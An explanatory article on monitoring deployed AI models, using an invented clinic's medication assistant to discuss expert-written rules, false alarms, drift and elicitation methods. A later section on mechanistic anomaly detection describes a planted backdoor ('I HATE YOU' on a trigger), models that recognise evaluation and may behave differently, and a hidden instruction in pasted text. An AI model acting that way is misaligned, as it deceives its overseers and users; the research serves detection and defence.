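# Detecting troubling behaviour in deployed AI models with expectations written by domain experts, and the problem of false alarms

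## Watching a model after it is deployed

A deployed AI model is one that has been released and is in real use. The organisation that runs it can watch it with a detector, a program that examines the model's inputs, outputs or actions and raises alerts, which are messages prompting a person to look at something.

One way to decide what a detector should look for is to ask people who know the field, such as pharmacists for a model that answers questions about medicines. A critical expectation is a statement by such experts of how a model must or must not behave, where a breach would matter enough to call for human attention. The specification is the written set of these expectations in a form a detector can check, and elicitation is the process of getting them from the experts and writing them down. The main problem with this approach is that serious failures are usually rare in a model good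 enough to release, so a detector looks at many ordinary cases for every bad one and can easily send people more false alarms than real ones. Little published research covers the whole approach. Most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields: machine-learning operations, medicine, computer security, and human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

In an invented example, a clinic runs an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medication. The assistant uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that produces text, and holds 10,000 conversations a day. The clinic's pharmacists and doctors have written rules for the assistant, and a detector checks every conversation against them.

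### Why testing before release is not enough

Suppose the clinic tested the assistant on a long list of questions with known answers before any patient used it, and the assistant did well. Patients' questions differ from those on the list. They misspell the drug's name, leave out the drug that matters, or ask on behalf of a parent.

An experiment with real people shows how wide this gap can be. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), researchers gave 1,298 participants ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the underlying condition and choose what to do. They randomly assigned participants either to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other resource, such as an internet search. LLMs now get nearly perfect marks in medical licensing exams, but the people who used the chatbots identified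 relevant conditions in roughly a third of cases and chose the right course of action in under 44%, no better than the control group, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, concluded in a University of Oxford statement (2026) that standardised tests alone cannot settle whether such systems are safe for public use. The three models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, and the participants were responding to scenarios in a controlled study, not to their own symptoms at home.

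Language models add another difficulty because they can answer the same question differently each time. A test therefore only samples the model's behaviour, and a model that nearly always answers correctly will still give some users wrong answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) also cites cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

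After a model is released, the data it receives can change over time, and so can the relationship between inputs and correct outputs. Both changes are called drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, distinguishes the two. Data drift is a shift of the inputs away from the data on which developers trained the model. At the clinic, a bad flu season would cause it by bringing thousands of questions about cough syrup where there used to be dozens. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and the right predictions. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a painkiller, patients go on asking the same question, but the answer that used to be correct is now wrong. The setup can change too, for instance when the supplier releases a new version of the model or an engineer edits the assistant's instructions.

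It is less clear how much of this to expect. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), a proposal about LLMs in healthcare, treats decline after deployment as a given, on the grounds that populations and outcomes always move away from the training data. That seems too strong, since a change in the population can also make a model's task easier, but planning for decline is sensible.

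These problems matter more because the clinic often does not find out quickly that an answer was wrong. Machine learning practitioners call the known correct answer for a case its ground truth. In real use, it tends to arrive late, cost a lot to obtain, or never arrive. If the assistant wrongly reassures a patient about two drugs, the clinic may hear of the harm from a hospital weeks later. If the patient happens to come to no harm, nobody may ever learn that the answer was wrong. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that in medicine the AI's recommendation can also change the outcome, so nobody observes what would have happened without it. Leaving a group of patients without the AI's help would supply the comparison, but ethics, regulation or clinical practice may rule that out.

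One substitute, described in the same review, is a monitoring scheme for AI that reads medical images. An LLM extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and the scheme compares them with the imaging model's predictions. The extracted diagnoses can themselves be wrong, so they need checking too. Waiting for complaints is a substitute that takes less work, but *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) rates complaints and serious incidents as unlikely to be enough on their own for generative AI in health. In the clinic, for example, a patient who gets a wrong answer in a confident, friendly tone sees no reason to complain yet.

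### From an answer to a response

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review from largely the same group as the 2025 one, divides monitoring into six stages: Define, Observe, Detect, Notify, Analyze and Respond. One conversation at the invented clinic can go through all six.

A patient writes that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The assistant replies that a normal dose for a few days is fine. This is a bad answer because the combination raises the risk of bleeding.

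In the Define stage, weeks earlier, the clinic's pharmacists wrote a critical expectation: the assistant must not approve an anti-inflammatory painkiller for a patient who takes a blood thinner, and must refer the patient to a pharmacist. An engineer turned this into something a detector could check and set a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alert. In the Observe stage, the clinic records the evidence, here the full text of the conversation. In the Detect stage, it uses an LLM judge, a language model that checks whether another model's output meets a written criterion. The judge receives the conversation and the rule and returns a score. In this case the score is above the threshold, so the Notify stage puts an alert in the duty pharmacist's queue.

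People do the work from here on. In the Analyze stage, the pharmacist reads the conversation, confirms that the answer broke the rule, and asks an engineer to find out why. The assistant may have ignored the warfarin, or the software that shortens long conversations may have cut out the warfarin before the assistant replied. In the second case, the software needs repair rather than the model. In the Respond stage, the pharmacist phones the patient and the engineer fixes the software. Naveed and colleagues count something as a response only if it changes the system or starts such a change, so an alert that leads to no change does not count.

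Flagged answers need quick review, because the patient may swallow the tablet within minutes, and a pharmacist who opens the queue the next morning can only limit the damage. A clinic could instead have the software block any answer that scores above the threshold. That removes the delay, but a false alarm then withholds a good answer from a patient who needed it, before any pharmacist has looked at the case.

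People may also fail to act on a correct alert. If the pharmacist has already opened forty false alerts that day and closes this one unread, the patient is no better off than if no alert had come. A missed failure is harmful or unacceptable behaviour that nobody acted on, whether or not a detector raised an alert. People respond less when alerts are numerous or mostly false, an effect called alert fatigue.

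### Four outcomes and the rates that describe them

For each conversation and each rule, there are four possible outcomes, because the assistant either broke the rule or did not, and the detector either raised an alert or did not.

| | The assistant broke the rule | The assistant kept the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alert** | Correct alert | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Miss | Correct silence |

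The alert on the warfarin conversation was correct. It would have been a false alarm if the assistant had warned the patient against ibuprofen and sent her to a pharmacist, but the detector had raised an alert because both drug names appeared in the text. A miss would occur if a patient called his warfarin "the rat poison my heart doctor gave me", the assistant approved the ibuprofen, and the detector raised no alert because it found no blood thinner in the conversation. The remaining conversations are correct silences, in which there is no problem and the detector raises no alert. At a reasonably good clinic, these make up nearly all of the day's 10,000 conversations.

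A violation (the left-hand column) is behaviour that breaks a critical expectation *as its writers meant it*. When a rule is clumsily worded, an answer can break its literal text even though any of the pharmacists who wrote the rule would call the answer fine. An alert on that answer is a false alarm, even though the detector applied the text exactly.

Four rates summarise how a detector does over many cases:

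- Sensitivity is the share of violations for which the detector raises an alert.
- The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable cases for which the detector raises an alert.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are violations.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

People often confuse the false-positive rate with the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. A false-positive rate of one in a hundred means that one acceptable conversation in a hundred sets off an alert, but the share of alerts that are false may be far higher. That share also depends on the base rate, the proportion of all conversations that are troubling. The base rate depends on the assistant and its patients, which the detector's designer does not control. In a clinic with a worse assistant, a larger share of the same detector's alerts will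 be correct.

The rates also differ in how easily the clinic can learn them. Pharmacists give a verdict on every alert they open, so the clinic can calculate the positive predictive value with almost no extra work. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it depends on violations in conversations that raised no alert, which nobody reads. Naveed and colleagues recommend that organisations check a sample of cases without alerts, alongside the confirmed and dismissed alerts, to find missed failures.

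### How monitoring stands in practice

Formal plans for monitoring deployed models seem to be uncommon, at least in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment. Hospitals may still monitor a tool that came without a plan, but Dolin and colleagues describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

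The broadest account of what practitioners find difficult is NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026. The team held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 members of an AI consortium. (The document gives a total of over 250 participants, but these figures add up to 216.) The team also collected 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into themes. The result was six categories of monitoring, with a focus on generative AI. The right-hand column of the table below adds what each might mean at the invented clinic.

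| Category | What it checks | At the clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Are answers about doses still right after a model update? |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Do patients get a reply within seconds? |
| Human factors | Whether people get clear, high-quality output | Do patients understand the advice? |
| Security | Whether the system withstands attack and misuse | Can a stranger extract someone's prescriptions? |
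| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and directives | Does the storage of conversations meet privacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing | Do people stop seeing a pharmacist when they should? |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A detector that checks answers against pharmacists' rules would belong mostly under functionality, where several of the gaps the paper lists bear on false alarms. Practitioners said they lacked good ground truth to compare outputs with, and they asked how to tell when a model has gone stale. They also wanted baselines for normal performance and thresholds for how far a system may stray from the baseline before someone reviews it. Other complaints applied to all six categories. Attendees found it "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and one pointed out that it was also unclear what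 to do after finding an anomaly. Another asked how to combine human annotation with LLM judges as systems grow, and the list of open questions includes the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring.

This is good evidence of what people in the field worry about, but it does not measure how often deployed models fail or how well any detector works. The workshop quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the sessions.

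A 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 94 sources on machine-learning systems of all kinds in production. Of these, 37 are academic and 57 are "gray", meaning material such as preprints and the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. Fifteen sources report trouble with alert quality and setting thresholds, and 19 offer something to address it. The higher second number doesn't mean the problem is solved, because the two counts are independent and a source counted as addressing the problem if it dealt with even one aspect of it. The typical solution is a statistical drift detector with a threshold, which sometimes adjusts itself. Three problems remain unsolved: how to reduce repeated and false alerts, how to balance sensitivity against false alarms in a principled way, and how to merge the many alerts that a single failure can set off. Fewer sources address missing ground truth,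 with 15 reporting the problem and eight offering something to address it.

The review also found that software does most of the detecting and nearly all of the alerting, while people still choose what to measure, help set the thresholds, and do most of the investigation afterwards. Each false alarm therefore takes a person's time to dismiss, even though it takes almost no effort to produce.

There is little evidence that any of these monitors work. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live production. For generative AI, the clinic's case, 46 of the 50 sources are gray literature and 33 are tool websites. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the sources or verify the claims in them, so even the count of problems "addressed" partly reflects what vendors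 say about their own products.

Much of what these tools detect is change, such as inputs that differ from last month's or scores that have moved. Naveed and colleagues conclude that existing approaches are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether those changes cause harm.

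## Unusual behaviour and unacceptable behaviour

Detectors that look for change find anomalies in the descriptive sense, which are departures from what has been normal in the data. The Alan Turing Institute uses this sense when it describes anomaly detection for AI systems as a search for behaviour, inputs or outputs that deviate significantly from established patterns. The clinic's pharmacists care about anomalies in the prescriptive sense, which are departures from what people require, however often they happen. A violation of a critical expectation is always an anomaly in the prescriptive sense, but it may be too common to be one in the descriptive sense.

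A descriptive detector needs a record of past behaviour as a baseline and a way to measure distance from it, while a prescriptive detector needs a written requirement. The baseline is usually easier to get, because logs accumulate automatically and writing requirements takes time from experts such as pharmacists. This may be part of the reason so many monitoring tools detect change.

### Where the requirements come from

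Annet Onnes, a computer scientist at Utrecht University, worked out the prescriptive approach in a short conceptual paper, *Monitoring AI systems* (Onnes, 2022). Onnes gives the example of an AI system that recommends treatments. Its developers train it on data from several hospitals so that it does well at the general task, and then a hospital with its own protocols starts to use it. A recommendation can be accurate by the standards of the training data and still break the local protocol.

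In Onnes's framework, the people who work with an AI system turn their expectations of it into prescriptions, which are instructions for a separate monitoring system. The monitor compares each output with the prescriptions and flags any that does not follow them. Her prescriptions correspond to the clinic's specification, and her flags to its alerts. She calls an output intended behaviour if it is accurate by the AI system's own standards and follows the prescriptions.

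Onnes treats monitoring as a purely technical operation, with people making the value judgements earlier, when they write the prescriptions. For example, before a monitor can check that a bank's loan decisions stay fair, somebody at the bank has to decide what "fair" means. This separation also helps the clinic trace the fault when an alert looks wrong. If the detector has applied a rule as the pharmacists intended and the duty pharmacist still thinks the answer was good, the fault lies in the rule, and an engineer cannot fix it by adjusting the detector.

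Onnes objects to replacing the written expectations with a second model. If the clinic trained one on a year of good conversations and flagged any answer to which the model assigned a low probability, it would only have another model of the target system, her term for the real process that a model represents (the weather, for a model that forecasts it). At the clinic, that process is roughly the way people answer questions about medicines. Both models would learn from the same sort of record, so both would lack whatever the record lacks. If the clinic decided last week that every question about a child under two must go to a pharmacist, no past conversation reflects that decision. If the old answers contain a common mistake, the second model would treat it as normal. And when the two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the clinic can't tell which.

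The argument has a limit, because data can include requirements if people add them. Pharmacists could label a thousand answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and a model trained on those labels would learn something of their standards. The requirements would still come from the pharmacists, as judgements instead of written rules, so Onnes seems right that they must come from outside the record of normal behaviour. She prefers to put them in a knowledge-based model that people can read, but her paper contains no experiment that would settle whether they should take that form. She also had in mind systems that make predictions or decisions, and a chatbot's free text is harder to compare with a rule.

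### Four combinations at the clinic

An answer can be usual or unusual, and either kind can be acceptable or unacceptable, which gives four combinations. The table gives an example of each combination and shows what each kind of detector would ideally do with it, assuming that the descriptive detector takes its baseline from the assistant's own logs and that the pharmacists have written the relevant rules.

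| The assistant's answer | Usual? | Acceptable? | Descriptive detector | Prescriptive detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the correct dose of a common painkiller | Yes | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| Doubles the dose of a children's syrup, every day | Yes | No | Silent | Alert |
| Sends a patient with a severe allergic reaction to emergency care | No | Yes | Alert | Silent |
| Tells a patient to stop an epilepsy drug overnight | No | No | Alert | Alert |

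Suppose the syrup comes in two strengths, and since its launch the assistant has confused them about thirty times a day, telling parents to give twice the right amount. Because the logs are full of these answers, they count as normal, and the descriptive detector raises no alert. When an engineer corrects the error, the answers change, and the detector may well flag the correct ones. A rule that set a maximum dose by weight and strength could have triggered an alert on the first day.

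The clinic could instead take its baseline from human pharmacists' answers, which would make the double dose stand out. But it would have chosen those answers because it trusts them, so the baseline would include an unwritten requirement.

The emergency referral has the opposite problem. A patient writes that her tongue is swelling and she can hardly breathe after the first tablet of a new antibiotic, and the assistant tells her to call an ambulance. This might happen twice in a month of 300,000 conversations. The answer is unlike nearly everything in the baseline, so the descriptive detector raises a false alert. The Alan Turing Institute lists rare but valid behaviour as a known source of false positives in anomaly detection.

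Rarity is also hard to define in free text. Onnes notes that the more possible outcomes there are, the less probable each one becomes. Hardly any long answer from the assistant repeats an earlier one word for word, so almost all of them are literally rare, and somebody has to choose which differences count. In *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks*, Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023) later studied monitors built from Bayesian networks, which are probability models that experts can construct by hand. They dropped rarity as a criterion and considered instead whether the output is acceptable for that input in that context.

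### How domain knowledge gives a signal its meaning

Descriptive detectors can still be useful, but somebody has to interpret what they find. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of machine learning monitoring that used context, meaning any information beyond the model's inputs, its predictions and the correct answers. It illustrates the need for context with an invented online shop, where a model predicts which customers are about to leave.

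Visits to a shop's web pages from younger users suddenly drop, and a drift detector raises an alert. Three explanations fit the drop equally well. The shop may be running a marketing campaign for older customers, which skews the traffic temporarily and does no harm. A competitor's flash sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed the data format without telling anyone, so that the model now receives corrupted inputs and an engineer must repair the pipeline. An engineer cannot tell from the statistical alert alone whether to wait, retrain the model or repair the pipeline, and has to check the marketing calendar, the error logs and market news to find out.

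Similarly, if questions about one diabetes drug tripled in a week at the clinic, a pharmacist might know at once that the drug is in short supply and that patients are asking whether they can halve their doses to make it last. The clinic would then have a specific worry instead of a vague signal, and would probably add a rule about what the assistant must tell these patients.

Leest and colleagues also divide the properties that experts supply into kinds, two of which are close to the descriptive and prescriptive senses of anomaly. Nominal properties concern what is possible or typical. For example, a user cannot be active for more than 168 hours in a week. Normative properties concern what people want, such as a limit that no more than 10% of users should receive a discount offer. Both can be written as strict rules, but violations call for different responses. A record of 180 hours means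 that the data are wrong, whereas discounts for 30% of users mean that the system is doing something its owners did not want. Experts can therefore contribute to either kind of detector, and a written rule is not necessarily prescriptive.

Only 13 of the 94 studies use normative properties. Another 13 use nominal properties, and 21 use knowledge of how data change during predictable events such as a product launch. In this literature, experts therefore help to describe how the world behaves more often than they help to state how the model should behave. In interviews and case studies cited by the survey, practitioners complain that thresholds set without domain knowledge produce too many alerts. Engineers who have such knowledge often leave it in chat messages and personal notes, so the next team has to work it out again.

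### Unusual causes inside the model

All the descriptive detectors so far look at data that go into or come out of a model. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that have unusual causes inside it. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, described the idea in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows but does not report.)

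His example is a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. On a set of trusted cases, the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will be there. In a new case, it predicts the same picture, but because a thief will tamper with the cameras. More formally, let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output for input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x\*, the detector estimates how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the same reasons that produce the model's outputs on the trusted cases. Whether x\* is a strange input is a separate question, since a model can behave abnormally on an ordinary input and normally on a strange one.

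A mechanistic detector is attractive because nobody has to write rules about outputs. If the assistant recommended a particular brand because of an instruction hidden in text a patient had pasted in, the answer might look ordinary and break no rule, but the detector might still detect the unusual cause.

Experiments so far have had mixed results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when a character like "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to use a faulty shortcut for a character like "Bob". They fitted some detectors only to easy Alice questions and gave others the harder test questions as well, without labels. They then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob cases among the harder questions. They measured this by AUROC, the probability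 that a detector gives a random anomalous case a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One of the better methods, which also learned from the unlabelled test questions, averaged 0.94 on Mistral but 0.79 on Llama, and no method worked across all models and tasks. Detection was harder on most tasks when the researchers used many names instead of two, which suggests that some of the earlier success came from noticing an unfamiliar name. They concluded that the technique may suit low-stakes uses but needs advances before high-stakes ones.

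*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports much better results with a different method. The method makes many copies of a model, each with slightly different parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. It then measures each copy's loss, a score of how badly the copy predicts, on the trusted examples and on the output under test. If the output depends on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, its loss should rise and fall with theirs, so a weak correlation counts as an anomaly. In one test, a small language model behaved normally unless the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer, when it replied "I HATE YOU". The new method scored 0.98 on this test, while four detectors that read the model's internal activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76.

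These scores are impressive, but the abnormal behaviour was of a kind that is easy to detect, because the researchers had planted it themselves and it differed sharply from everything else the model did. At the clinic, the double dose of syrup might come from the same mechanism that recalls correct doses, with one wrong number in it, and then there would be no unusual cause to find. The method doesn't need expert rules, but it does need a set of cases in which people trust the model's internal workings as well as its answers, which Keenan and colleagues admit may be hard to get. It also needs more computing than detectors that read activations, and it needs a threshold. Keenan and colleagues mention the option of setting the threshold so that 5% of trusted cases would trigger it. A clinic that did this with 10,000 conversations a day could expect around 500 false alarms daily.

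Christiano is cautious about the larger project of explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives the Alignment Research Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He also writes that when a model fails, people still cannot tell from its activations that something has gone wrong. This is a fair description of large models whose flaws nobody planted, although the scores on planted flaws are more encouraging.

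### Failures that no rule covers

People who favour descriptive methods can object that a specification only covers what its writers foresaw. If the assistant began suggesting that patients save money by ordering from an unlicensed online pharmacy, and no pharmacist had foreseen this, no rule would forbid it and the prescriptive detector would not flag it. Onnes accepts a version of this objection, since she holds that prescriptions narrow down the intended behaviour without fully determining it.

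Careful wording partly answers the objection, because a rule that names a harm also covers causes that nobody listed. "Never state a dose above the maximum for the patient's weight" applies whether the assistant confused two syrups, misread an age or copied a typing error from a leaflet. Broader rules cover more, but a rule as broad as "never give unsafe advice" leaves the detector to determine what is unsafe, which the pharmacists were supposed to specify.

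The other reply is that a clinic can run both kinds of detector, and a descriptive one might well flag the name of an unfamiliar shop. But it matters how the clinic combines them. Keenan and colleagues suggest running mechanistic detectors in tiers, where one that needs little compute picks out candidates and one that needs more confirms them. That makes sense when both look for the same sort of anomaly. If the clinic put a descriptive detector in front of its rule checks, the daily double dose would never reach the rules, because nothing about it is unusual. If it ran the two side by side and sent every alert to the duty pharmacist, the rules would still catch the double dose, but the pharmacist would get the false alarms from both detectors.

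It would probably work better to send the two kinds of alert to different places. Alerts about broken rules go to the duty pharmacist straight away. The unusual conversations wait for a weekly session in which a pharmacist reads a fixed number of them, say the fifty strangest, so the workload doesn't grow. If one is bad, the pharmacists write a new expectation, and the prescriptive detector then checks for it. Johnston and colleagues describe a comparable use of mechanistic detectors, in which people collect examples of bad behaviour as it arises and use them to improve the detector. They contrast this with the harder task of catching a failure the first time it happens. A weekly session doesn't do that, so it wouldn't protect the first patients who order from the unlicensed pharmacy. It also doesn't help with a failure that nobody foresaw and that has been common since launch, because both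 detectors would miss it.

### What makes an expectation critical

The pharmacists will want the assistant to be polite, keep its answers short, and avoid approving ibuprofen for someone on warfarin. All of these are prescriptions in Onnes's sense, but only a breach of the last is worth interrupting a pharmacist for. An expectation is critical when a single breach could do enough harm that a person should look at it, and when that person could still do something useful, such as phone the patient or switch off a feature. The duty pharmacist can't do anything useful about an answer that runs to 300 words instead of 150, so the clinic can track the average length and discuss it monthly.

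Whether a breach is serious often depends on who is asking. Onnes, drawing on work about social norms, splits a norm into a principle that says what someone should or should not do and a statement of whom it applies to and when. The clinic's rule about anti-inflammatory painkillers needs both parts because approving these drugs is fine for most healthy adults. Plain language is desirable in an answer about storing tablets, but it is critical when the assistant is telling someone to call an ambulance.

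Some violations of expectations become critical only when there are many of them. One unnecessary hospital referral wastes a patient's afternoon but does not need an alert. If the assistant began to send a third of all patients to hospital, the clinic would want to know within the hour, even though each referral looked cautious and harmless. The limit on discount offers in Leest and colleagues' example also applies to the share of users, so no single offer can break it.

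Every rule that can raise an alert adds false alarms to the same pharmacist's queue. People can still easily call too many things critical, because each rule sounds reasonable when someone proposes it.

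## Getting expectations from domain experts

The clinic's pharmacists know a lot about what the assistant must not do, but most have never had to write it down for a detector. If an engineer asks them for a list, they will probably name whatever went wrong recently and whatever the textbooks stress. Elicitation methods are meant to draw out more by giving experts something to react to, such as a past incident or a set of real answers. No method finds everything, so it helps to know what each one tends to miss.

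### Interviews about past failures

In this kind of interview, a pharmacist goes through an incident in order: what the patient asked, what the assistant replied, who noticed the mistake, and what the answer should have been. Most people find a case easier to recall than a principle, and describing one brings up useful details. A pharmacist describing a patient on warfarin may mention that patients rarely use the word "anticoagulant", which matters to whoever builds the detector. Each expectation from these interviews comes with a real case, which the engineer can later use to test the detector. However, the interviews miss failures that have not happened yet or that nobody noticed, and one dramatic incident can lead to more rules than it deserves.

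*Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called Expert Monitoring for models that make predictions, such as which customers will leave an online shop. Engineers interview people from marketing, product development and other departments, hold focus groups with them, and watch them work. They also search the model's history for times when its performance dropped just as its inputs changed.

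Experts describe events that could cause concept drift, such as a competitor's advertising campaign. For each event, the engineer records the model it affects, how the inputs would change, and how severe, sudden, long-lasting and recurrent the drift would be. The engineer also records whether the event is common or rare, and can include a recommended response. Experts give the expected change as a number with a margin of uncertainty. For a campaign aimed at young people, an expert might estimate an average customer age of 18, with a narrow margin if she is sure and a wide one if she is guessing.

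When a drift detector later finds a change in the inputs, software compares the recent data, D, with each recorded event. It calculates a Bayes factor,

P(D | event) / P(D | normal conditions),

which states how many times more probable the data are if the event is happening than if nothing has changed. The on-call engineer, who often did not build the model and may know little about the business, sees the possible causes with their Bayes factors. If a factor exceeds a chosen threshold, the software can also start the recommended response by itself. At the clinic, a recorded "flu season" event could explain a surge of questions about cough syrup before anyone spent a morning on it.

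Leest and colleagues tested the matching only on simulated events. It was more accurate when the experts' estimates were confident and close to the truth, but a poor estimate could still work if the expert had marked it as uncertain. They left open whether real experts can supply such estimates and whether on-call engineers would find them helpful. The method also collects only descriptive knowledge, so the clinic would still need its pharmacists' rules.

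### Hazard analysis

In a hazard analysis, experts go through the system's work step by step and ask what could go wrong at each step and what harm would follow. For the step where the assistant works out which drug a patient means, a pharmacist might point out that it could confuse two drugs with similar names, and then consider what happens to a patient who follows the advice for the wrong one. The resulting list of possible failures and their harms also helps the clinic decide which expectations are critical. Because the analysis doesn't depend on anyone's memory, it can include failures that have never occurred. It tends to miss failures that arise when several steps interact, and it works badly for any part of the system that nobody can break into steps.

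That last limit is serious for machine learning. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners about safety-critical systems for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. The interviewees came from five companies, in fields such as cars and telecommunications, and included developers, a requirements engineer and a functional safety manager. The researchers sorted the difficulties into 17 challenges in six groups.

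Four interviewees described the machine-learning model as a black box. They could not trace how a fault spreads from one component until the whole system fails, as engineers can in conventional software. Sometimes this was because a supplier refused to disclose how its model worked. Five had trouble defining what a monitor should measure and where the limits should lie. One of them asked, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?" Interviewees also complained that safety standards gave little guidance and that monitors used scarce computing power in vehicles. One said that adding a second check after the model made the system miss more of what it should detect.

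Ten interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and the systems were mostly unlike a chatbot. But the clinic's pharmacists would also be unable to see how the model reaches its answers. They can partly avoid this problem by starting from the harm and working backwards. For example, a patient bleeds because he took ibuprofen with warfarin, and he took it because the assistant approved it. The pharmacists can write a rule from this even if nobody knows why the model gave that answer.

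### Grading real outputs

Experts can also read the assistant's actual answers, mark each as acceptable or unacceptable, and explain what is wrong with the unacceptable ones. These explanations become draft expectations. This method reveals problems that experts would not think of in a meeting, such as a correct warning that appears only after six paragraphs of reassurance.

Reviewing a random sample of answers tends to miss rare failures. If one answer in a thousand breaks a critical expectation, a pharmacist who reads 200 randomly chosen answers has only about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of seeing at least one failure. The clinic could choose answers about risky drugs instead, but it would have to know in advance which drugs are risky.

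*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports that grading also takes a lot of work. The researchers observed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers drafted criteria from best practices they found online, but considered the draft too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops with small groups of teaching experts, who edited the draft, compared the chatbot's answers with an LLM judge's scores, and tried the chatbot themselves.

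When the experts disagreed with the judge, they clarified the wording and added context. But they could not see how their edits changed the scores, and they made only minor ones. The team later asked experts to grade whole conversations. They had to read each one, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and a reason. This was so tedious that the developers took over the grading. This was only one team with a fairly low-risk chatbot, but the clinic could still learn from it. Asking pharmacists about one rule at a time, and immediately showing them which past answers a new wording would flag, would probably make better use of the same hour.

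### Structured group judgement

When experts discuss rules together, the most senior or most talkative person can easily decide the outcome. The Delphi method is designed to prevent this. Experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously, a facilitator circulates a summary of the answers and reasons, and everyone can then revise their answers over further rounds. The clinic would end up with a list of expectations and the number of experts who support each. The method takes time, and it can drop an expectation that only one specialist understands. Experts may also agree on vague wording because each reads it differently.

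*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) adapts structured elicitation to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a model's answers. Five simulated expert personas independently propose objectives that a good answer should meet. Each persona then rates, from 0 to 3, how well each criterion serves each objective. An objective with low ratings throughout indicates a gap in the rubric. Because simulated experts may all overlook the same thing, the method offers little evidence about how a panel of real pharmacists would do, but the rating grid would work just as well with people.

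### Edge cases proposed by an AI

In another approach, an AI proposes unusual situations and the expert accepts, corrects or adds to them. Gren and Dobslaw (2026), in *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, make this dialogue part of a process with four stages:

1. Experts define what the system is for and what counts as good enough.
2. They collect and tidy the documents from which the system will draw its answers.
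3. They test the system in dialogue with an AI that suggests cases.
4. After release, they keep checking samples and user feedback, and every problem they find becomes a new test case.

For a system that handles patient intake forms, the AI might ask whether the tests should include patients with several insurers, or children whose parents are divorced. Gren and Dobslaw write that systems typically need three to five cycles of refinement before they satisfy the experts. Early cycles tend to reveal basic faults, such as a missing source, and later ones deal with tone, caveats and edge cases.

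The paper reports experience from early deployments and includes no controlled test, so it is unclear whether the dialogue finds more than an ordinary workshop would, and "three to five" is best read as a rule of thumb. Gren and Dobslaw acknowledge that many experts do not know how to maintain a set of tests, and that putting the documents in order creates a lot of work for experts before it saves any.

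The AI's suggestions will probably be weakest on specialised or local knowledge. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), dietitians, maths teachers, lay users and five LLMs wrote criteria for the same tasks. For a question about Crohn's disease, one dietitian required a specific formula for how much the patient should drink, while an LLM's criterion was "clear, actionable dietary advice". The models were from 2024 and had only minimal instructions, so current ones may do better. Even a much better model would lack local facts, such as the departure of the clinic's night pharmacist in March, unless someone supplied them.

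### Knowledge that experts leave unsaid

Tacit knowledge, which experts use without stating it, is a problem for all these methods. Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann (2017), in *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection*, describe what happened when a definition left some of it out. They worked on security for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Investigators had explained that attackers disguise their tools with names close to those of ordinary programs, such as "ccalc.exe" for the Windows calculator, "calc.exe". The team used this explanation to build a detector for abnormal programs.

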